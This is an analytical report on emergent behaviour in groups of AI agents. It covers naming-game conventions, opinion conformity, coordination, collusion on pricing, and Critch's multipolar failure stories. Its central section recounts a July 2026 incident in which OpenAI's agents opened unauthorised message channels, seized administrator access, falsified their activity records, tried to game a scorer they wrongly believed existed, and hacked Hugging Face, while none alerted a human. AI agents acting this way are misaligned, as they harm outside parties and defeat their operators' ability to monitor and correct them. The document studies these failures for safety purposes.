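*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the most worrying version of this as *emergent collective agency*. It defines the term as capability, goals or strategic behaviour that arises from interaction among agents and that no single agent has. Because any one of the three is enough, the definition covers a group that solves a problem none of its members could solve alone, even if the group does exactly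 what its operators want. Steering outcomes against operators requires something closer to a goal, an outcome the group keeps returning to. The report cites experiments on conventions and on roles as evidence of collective agency.

### How a convention forms

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five turns, including its partners' choices. The instructions described a game between two players and never mentioned a larger group, so no agent had a reason to aim for general agreement.

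The groups reached general agreement anyway. With three of the four models, one letter had taken over by about the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also converged. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent almost always kept its letter after a match (99.4% of the time in one model) and switched to its partner's after a mismatch (97.3%). This helps explain the agreement, because once chance makes one letter slightly more common, agents meet it more often, so more of them switch to it.

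In most models, either Q or M won more often than the other, even though the agents' first choices were close to even.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
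| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Claude's 26 to 14 split could be chance, because 40 flips of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The other three splits are too lopsided to be chance.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the third turn. An agent that had played M, met Q, switched to Q and then met M went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each copy therefore has the bias but shows it only after certain histories, so a test of one agent with an empty memory would miss it. The bias is harder to find than the checkers' tendency to overpay by £1, which appears in every payment.

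Bigger groups make the result more certain. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. For each pair of words, the favoured one won more often as the group grew, until it won every time the group reached agreement. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, GPT-4o's favoured word won 63% of runs in a small group and all of them in a large one. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". An operator who tests a handful of agents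 could easily miss an outcome that is certain in the full deployment.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

The last two columns of the table come from a further experiment. Once a group had agreed on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues made some agents always use the other. When these committed agents made up a large enough share of the group, the rest switched too. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Here it ranged from 2% to 67%, except that Llama 3.1 groups that started with everybody using Q moved to M without any committed agents.

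That last result looks like steering, because the group reaches M both from a mixed start and from complete agreement on Q. But the outcome isn't against the operators' will, since nobody minds which letter wins. If an operator tried to correct the group by controlling the committed agents, the operator would need 10 of the 24 agents to dislodge M from a Llama 3.1 group. An operator who can change the instructions could instead take M off the list.

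In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the conventions are spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move is to repeat a successful choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing published research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code discards the alternatives after a match, which makes another match on the same word more likely whatever the model does.

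In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game. They asked the models how many opponents they had, and the models always answered one. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players and stuck to its first success would hinder general agreement, since different pairs start by matching on different letters. Recalling the textbook also doesn't explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention, or why the same letter keeps becoming the convention.

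The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points. The origin of a convention matters less to an operator than the dispute suggests, because a convention that agents recall from sociology papers may be just as hard to remove as one they invent. The origin matters more for predicting how agents will behave in other settings. If they coordinate well mainly in games they have read about, the results may not carry over to unfamiliar work.

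### When a group stays where it was pushed

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) removed that incentive. In most of its experiments, 50 copies of a model each held one of two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it every other agent's current opinion and asked for its own. The agents had no memory between turns.

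Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula closely fitted the chance that an agent would choose opinion A:

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, h is the model's own bias towards A, and β is how strongly agents respond to m and h together. Tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how a group can get stuck. Suppose β is 2 and only 3.5% of the agents currently support A, so m = −0.93.

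- **Weak leaning (h = 0.1).** In an evenly divided group, an agent would choose A 60% of the time. In this group, it chooses A only 3.5% of the time, so support for A stays at 3.5%.
- **Strong leaning (h = 0.5).** In an evenly divided group, an agent would choose A 88% of the time. In this group, it chooses A 15% of the time. If everyone answers again and again, support rises from 3.5% to 15%, 31%, 62% and then 95%.

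Both groups would move to A from an even start, but only the second can return to A after being pushed to B.

De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. They also added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 that was discussing gender, then removed them once the majority had changed sides. The group stayed on its new side. When the topic was energy, the group went back to favouring renewables after the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

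This comes closer to testing persistence than the other experiments do, but it doesn't test correction. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, which may or may not be what an operator wants. After they removed the stubborn agents, they did not try to bring the group back. Enough stubborn agents on the other side can flip the majority again. An operator could also stop telling the agents what the others think, which would leave them no majority to follow.

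The agents in these groups only had to name a letter or take a side, but a minority can also make a group less accurate on questions that have a right answer. Reid and colleagues report that one persuasive hostile agent in a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### Whether a group knows more than its members

A convention makes agents more alike, but many tasks require them to divide the work. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked whether agents can do this without anyone assigning the parts.

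In one game, each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 173, ten agents that all reason in the same way will never hit it, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. Seven agents could say 17 and three could say 18, but nobody tells them who should say which.

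Riedl wanted to detect this kind of coordination from the guesses alone. His measure uses *mutual information*, the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's next error depends only on whether their guesses match. Knowing one agent's guess doesn't help predict the error, but knowing both is enough to predict it exactly. Information available only from the two guesses together is called *synergy*. If the agents always guess alike, and that guess determines the next error, either guess provides the same information, which is then called *redundant*.

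One of his tests gives each group a score:

score = information in the group's current error about its next error − the sum of the information in each agent's guess about that next error.

In the first example, the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit, so the group carries information that no member carries alone. In the second, it is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit, because the formula subtracts the same bit twice. Riedl then shuffled the guesses to break the links between agents and checked whether the real scores were higher than the shuffled ones. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind before anyone describes a group as more than the sum of its parts.

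Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first explained the game, the second also gave each agent an invented character, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might guess.

The scores were above the shuffled baseline under all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Tested individually, only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. A second test, for synergy in pairs of agents, was positive in 37% of groups with the plain instructions, 44% with characters and 18% with the instruction to think about others.

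With that instruction, sets of three agents carried information about the group's next error, which they did not detectably do under the other two sets of instructions. More groups also contained agents with lasting differences in how they guessed. Riedl concludes that the instruction turns a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. But these groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although the two together did.

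It is also debatable how much of this coordination was unassigned. The third set of instructions told agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Riedl didn't say which agent should guess high, but he more or less asked for a division of roles, and he also set the goal of hitting the target. The experiment therefore shows agents working out how to coordinate on a goal their operator gave them, not a group acquiring a goal of its own. If one sentence in the instructions produces the coordination, an operator can probably prevent it by deleting that sentence.

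In 7,150 preliminary games, each extra member reduced these groups' odds of success by about 8%. Larger groups agree on a letter more predictably but have more trouble dividing up a number. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed at the game, and agents running on Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

When two sellers offer the same product, each can win customers by charging slightly less, so competition should push the price down towards cost. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could instead learn to keep prices above that level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as autonomous algorithmic collusion, since nobody designs the programs to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that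 language-model agents also quickly reach such prices, partly because of concern about price wars.

An invented market shows why that concern is enough. A product costs £6 to make, and 100 customers a week will pay up to £10 for it. If both sellers charge £10, each serves 50 customers and earns 50 × £4 = £200 a week. A seller that cuts its price to £9 serves all 100 and earns £300. If its rival then cuts to £7 and the first seller has to match, each earns 50 × £1 = £50 a week. The first cut brings in an extra £100 once and costs £150 every week afterwards. Two agents that expect this will both keep their prices at £10 without communicating.

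LLM agents can coordinate on more than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents running simulated firms chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided up the market.

Each pricing agent works for a different firm, so these experiments come closer than the others to a world of many operators. The agents coordinate without being assigned to, but this isn't out-steering, because the firms profit from the high prices and the customers who lose don't operate the agents. It could become out-steering if a firm had forbidden its agent to keep prices high and the agent did so anyway, or if the agents colluded on an online marketplace that bans collusion and has the right to suspend them.

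Even then, an operator who wants lower prices can probably get them by changing the instructions, though it may be hard to guess which words will work. Fish and colleagues found that small, innocent-looking changes to the wording had a large effect on prices. A single firm also has more power over prices than either tenant had over the office temperature. When one seller cuts its price to £7, its rival has to follow, which reinforces the correction instead of weakening it.

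### An experiment with an operator in it

The naming, opinion and guessing experiments mostly used copies of a single model in simple games. Outside the laboratory, agents with different owners already meet. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running project by the organisation Sage, whose agents were tasked with contacting agents elsewhere. The agents built a public page for introductions and revised its conventions when outside agents had trouble with them. OpenAI's agents also invented norms during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Neither case had a control group.

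The more serious gap is that the pressure on a group came from committed or stubborn agents, never from an operator with the authority to correct the group. An experiment could add such an operator by adapting the naming game to the invoice company. Two checkers would each choose code A or B for an invoice and earn points only if their choices matched. Code A, which the company wants, would send the invoice for a second check, and code B would not.

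1. **Vary the start.** Begin some groups with empty memories, some with everyone using A and some with everyone using B, and count how many end at B.
2. **Correct the groups that end at B.** Begin with a mild correction, such as telling a few agents to use A. Then tell all of them, clear their memories, replace half of them and finally change the model.
3. **Withdraw each correction.** Watch whether B comes back, and how quickly.
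4. **Correct single agents in the same way.** Pair each of these with a scripted partner that plays a fixed sequence of codes, so that there is no group to influence it.

The fourth step tests whether resistance to correction comes from the individual model or from the group. If telling every agent to use A works on 95% of single agents but only 40% of groups, the difference of 55 percentage points comes from the interaction between agents. If it works equally well on both, the group adds no resistance. A group that kept returning to B after corrections that worked on single agents would be out-steering the company with respect to those corrections.

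The same experiment could test what happens with several operators. Four companies could each own six of the 24 agents and instruct only their own. If the agents behaved like Llama 3.1 in the naming game, overturning the stronger convention would take 10 committed agents. No company could do that alone, but two acting together could, with 12 agents between them.

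## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this experiment. It started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two events disrupted the group, though nobody designed either as a test. OpenAI erased an earlier message board two days before the agents built new ones, and a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running partway through the attack.

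OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning and from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

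### How isolated agents found one another

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof of success. Some of the tasks, 30% to 40% according to ExploitGym's creators, are impossible because the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

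Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they all installed software from one shared service, where they could see traces of what other agents had installed. On the evening of July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message on the service to ask for ideas. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

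Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it. OpenAI dates the main board's first entry to about 16:00, while Wijk and colleagues date its first message to about 23:00. Both may be right, because PHASEONE10841 made test entries for about seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

Most agents never took part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, at most 6% of them joined the board. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join if its task was hard and it had been reasoning for a long time. Some agents had reasoning limits high enough to let them run for days.

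### How the board organised its work

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned". OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Much of the agents' later work was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

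About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 recognised it as an exact duplicate and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over the research. The new agent chose a name to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841. It then sent out hundreds of assignments for projects aimed at the imagined scorer, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

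The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. A job could have an owner, and any agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop a step it objected to. In one case, a file that a whole team needed disappeared, and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner came back and thanked the teammate.

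The rules didn't always work this well. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, and decided to change it back and post a veto. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that the other hadn't ordered. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 of them had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent, however, acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

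Vetoes could also limit what the group did to outsiders. An agent that had found someone's email credentials asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were taking part in a hacking campaign at the time, so the veto shows that the group kept some restraint, but not that this restraint extended to its most serious actions. Unlike the committees in Wentworth's model, the board could not enforce a veto.

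### Agents that gave up their own tasks

An agent could learn some things about the scorer only through experiments that ended its run. It could not use the results itself, but it could arrange for them to reach the board. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run such experiments.

Some volunteer agents seem to have destroyed their own runs. One agreed to test a way of resetting its system and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. During another experiment, seven agents stopped within five minutes, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused the seven stops.

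This is the clearest evidence that agents put the group's interests ahead of their own tasks, but they often gave up less than it appears. Recruiters told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose, since the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were probably already close to zero. But the agent that had invented this kind of experiment removed an ambitious version at the end of its own run, after estimating that it might carry a risk of more than 20% for a benefit of less than 5%.

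Agents shared discoveries even when they got nothing in return. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and explicit trades were rare. Many of these agents had only days or hours left to run, so the prospect of repayment doesn't explain most of the help. Copies of one model may be inclined to help each other, or OpenAI's training may have taught them to cooperate with any agent they met.

### Why agents joined the attack

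PHASEONE10841 began the search for Hugging Face logins on July 9, because it thought a restricted dataset there might contain useful records from a similar test. Another agent found working logins the next day. Agents then used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems and copy private data. Some agents falsified parts of their own activity records. On July 11, hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined.

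Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their motives. Each agent received 3.7 tags on average.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
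| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the software in its task | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined without being told to. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on the second motive and describes the agents as trying to steal answers. The investigators didn't check the tags in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since records of earlier attempts could have served either purpose.

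Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. Its refusal did not change what the others did, just as the consultancy teams went on without members who refused.

A search of all the transcripts found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it and didn't look for one, and some posted to the message board instead.

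If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. So either the chance for each agent was well below 1%, or the agents were not independent. Both are plausible, because almost all of them ran on the same model. An operator who counts on one agent in a large group to report the others gets little protection from the size of the group if all its members share a reluctance to report.

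### How reliable the account is

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six closely followed a list METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and what the agents did after July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlighted how narrow this period was. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public, and it let the investigators quote the agents' raw reasoning only 30 times.

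Wijk and colleagues state that they disclose anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

The investigators' data became more complete over three visits. The transcripts available on the second visit covered about 30% of the agents' activity. The final set covered slightly more than 90%, and the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

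A more serious weakness is that the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Three people could not have read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one did not mention that an agent's description of a change to Hugging Face's code was plainly deceptive. The investigators warn that the AI analysis may have made the group look more coordinated than it was, which makes the report weaker evidence that the attacking agents were unified.

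The two reports also disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI found no tampering that affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These entries were obvious small tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to find, so the transcripts are not a perfect record of what happened.

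### How unified the group was

About 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The instances understood each other's messages with surprisingly little explanation, perhaps because they shared so much training and were doing similar tasks. In this sense the group was close to being one entity, but each instance had its own context and had only the information it had found itself or read on the board.

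The agents had separate final goals, since passing one agent's task didn't help another agent pass its own. They shared the intermediate aim of finding a general way to pass, which any number of them could use. Such a method would have been useful even to agents that cared only about their own tasks, so their cooperation isn't evidence of a common final goal.

It is less clear how far the agents followed a single plan. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. So one agent had wide influence, but other agents sent around 90% of the assignments and led the attack on Hugging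 Face.

Agents also invented the same things separately. Two of them came up with personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently did not know about the first. If the agents had shared all their information, the second would not have needed to reinvent them. To an outside observer, this kind of correlation between copies can look like coordination.

The false belief about the scorer was very widespread, and over several days the agents on the board never established that the flags they already had would have been enough. A unified agent could have made the same mistake, because agents stopped running when they submitted an answer and couldn't report whether it had passed. But 1,200 independent researchers would probably have included more who doubted that the check existed. The copies had read the same paper in the same way, and newcomers then found their conclusion stated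 on the board as fact. Sharing information made the agents better at hacking, but it also led more of them to hack for the same mistaken reason.

The agents' behaviour on July 11 resembles that of a group agent under the causal definition. Once one agent had shown a way into Hugging Face, hundreds changed course, as the parts of a single agent would if its options had changed. But hundreds of separate agents with similar aims would also have changed course after reading the same announcement. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test like the one for the invoice deployment, where only one agent learns of the change.

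On this evidence, the group falls somewhere between the delivery company, whose drivers follow one plan, and the mathematicians on several continents, who broadly share a goal but have no common plan. Parts of the group had plans with owners, deadlines and recruits, but no plan covered the whole group. Most agents chose their own work after reading what others had posted.

### The erased board

OpenAI's agents had used message boards before. On May 12, during training, an agent that couldn't open a file it needed left a note in the shared service asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a group of agents using the service as a message board in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before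 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several such warnings.

On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It took the service offline and replaced it on July 6 with a clean copy, which erased every message on the old board. OpenAI also blocked the routes that agents had used to take control of the service, and it restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

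The first agents in the investigators' records began running at about 21:00 that evening. By 17:00 the next day, some were exchanging messages again. They had previously written notes in files, but had now found another way to leave text in the service.

This suggests that the board didn't depend on any particular message, and that new agents could rebuild it without help from old ones. It also suggests that an operator who tries to break up a group by wiping its shared notes, as the invoice company might, could gain less than a day.

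But the agents may have started on July 7 with habits learned in training. OpenAI had been training the research model during the weeks when the first board was in use. It also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and found that some had learned to improvise channels when the tool was switched off, which training sometimes rewarded. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data the other agent wasn't meant to have, rose sharply. Wiping the service deleted the messages but didn't change the model's weights, where the habit was stored. If the board came back because of this habit, its return is an example of correlation between copies rather than of a group defending itself.

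The agents were also in much the same circumstances as before, with impossible tasks and a shared service, and other persistent agents might have found the same solution without earlier practice. A fair comparison would require running the same test on a version of the model from before May, or on one that had never learned to collaborate. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has blocked access to the model, even for its own researchers.

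OpenAI was also repairing a security breach rather than trying to stop the agents from communicating. It says that the leaders responsible for its response did not then appreciate how much the communication mattered. The agents' board survived the repair, but it might not have survived a correction by people who knew it was there.

### The sudden stop on July 12

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Using AI analysis, the investigators identified 11 agents as the attack's most important coordinators, all of which had stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

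Many ordinary agents stopped too, so the group would have sent fewer messages even if its leaders didn't matter. The drop in messages alone therefore doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders and couldn't immediately replace them. Suppose that 60% of the agents had stopped. If messages also fell by 60%, the remaining agents were on average as active as before, and losing the leaders had no extra effect. If messages fell by 90%, the remaining agents were on average only a quarter as active as before (10% ÷ 40%), which would suggest that they were affected by the loss of leadership or had lost interest.

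The agents may have lost interest in the attack. It had produced nothing useful about the scorer, and the successor had already turned away from it after agents found no link between Hugging Face and their tasks. Nobody has established why the agents stopped, either. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and they hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. Without knowing the cause, we can't call the stop a correction by the operator.

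The attack continued on a smaller scale. OpenAI records that agents copied more private data later on July 12 and tried to change Hugging Face's source code on July 13. A new coordinator called CDA23 was active by about 07:30 that morning, 30 hours after the stop. It introduced the signed messages, apparently so that other agents could trust its orders, and helped direct a renewed effort against OpenAI's own service. The group could therefore find new leaders, at least while the board and some experienced agents remained.

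### What it took to stop the agents

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. Some agents still running noticed that their logins had stopped working and decided to wait, and one told the board that its route no longer worked. That day other agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

The board was still there, and a later set of agents found it and adopted the signing scheme. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to become administrators again. After July 6, by contrast, whatever carried over was probably in the weights, because OpenAI had erased the old board. An operator who replaced only the model, or only the stored files, would have left later agents one way to inherit earlier work.

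OpenAI eventually closed both. On July 20, it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, blocked ExploitGym from running and began cutting its research systems off from the service and the internet. By July 23, staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, although they found and stopped one more version on July 29. OpenAI also ended all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

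| Date | Disturbance | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI replaces the service and erases the first board | Agents are exchanging messages again by July 8 |
| July 12 | Many agents stop, for unknown reasons | Activity falls, and a new coordinator is active by July 13 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | The attack ends, but agents continue inside OpenAI's systems |
| July 20 to 29 | OpenAI removes the service and shuts the models down | The agents can no longer run |

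The three-part test gives different results for the message boards and for the attack. The boards were against OpenAI's will, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists communication through unauthorised channels among the models' misaligned actions. They also recurred from different starting points, in both training and testing and on unrelated tasks. They survived the deletion of their messages and the closing of some routes, but not the removal of the service and the models. The agents therefore out-steered OpenAI with respect to the July 6 correction, though OpenAI didn't know it was correcting them.

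The attack on Hugging Face was just as unwanted, but it happened on this scale only once. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It is unknown whether the attack would recur from other starting points. More than 90% of the board's established members joined once there was a way in, which suggests that it could recur wherever such a board formed and one agent found a similar opening.

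A much milder correction than a shutdown might also have prevented most of the attack. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven could still have started an attack, because a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and the first way in, but far fewer agents would have followed.

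## How competition can carry outcomes away from what every operator wants

OpenAI could eventually shut its agents down because it had authority over all of them. When AI systems belong to competing companies, nobody has that authority. Each company may control its own system, yet the systems together may produce an outcome that none of the companies wants, just as the two tenants' machines produced a temperature neither tenant had chosen.

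Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives the best-known account of how this could happen. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of a single dominant one. Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

### The Production Web

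The main story goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their own work.
2. Companies that don't automate start to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, negotiate faster than the rest and trade more and more with one another. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it.
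4. One of the companies builds software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.
6. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can prove harm in court, because competition law asks whether consumers are better off, and consumers have plenty of cheap goods.
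7. People finally become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production in its own industry. None of them aims at the ending.

Critch then tells three more versions of the story, which change who does what but end in the same way as the first. In the second, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In the third, the banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies until stricter countries give way. In the fourth, automated organisations trade in a digital currency, and much of the story happens within a year or two.

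### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that leads to an outcome largely regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Talking the whole group out of the restaurant can even be easier than talking one person out of it.

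In the Production Web, competition steers the outcome, as the shared plan does for the walkers going to the restaurant. Companies that produce faster win business from slower ones, whoever runs them and whichever jobs they automated first. If a regulator aligned or closed one company, its competitors would still have the same incentives, and one fewer rival.

Another of Critch's examples involves two countries that each promise to answer an attack with total destruction. A detection system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In one version machines launch the weapons automatically, and in the other people launch them on the machines' advice. Better detectors or a less dangerous way of deterring attacks would make the war less likely.

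A critic of Flint's definition of optimisation asked for an AI system that optimises without being an agent, and a market like the Production Web is a candidate. It would have a target, many starting points that lead to it, and a tendency to recover from disturbances. But Critch's four versions are weak evidence that a real market would behave this way, because a writer can make any number of stories end the same way. Critch prefers not to treat these processes as agents, and he thinks some are useful, such as competition to develop better regulation.

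### How selection works without anyone aiming at the result

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two groups of firms each produce 50 units a year. In one group, people review the AI's decisions, and output grows by 5% a year. The other group does without review and grows by 10%. After *t* years,

reviewing firms' share = 1.05ᵗ ÷ (1.05ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ).

| Year | Output with review | Output without review | Share with review |
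|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 81 | 130 | 39% |
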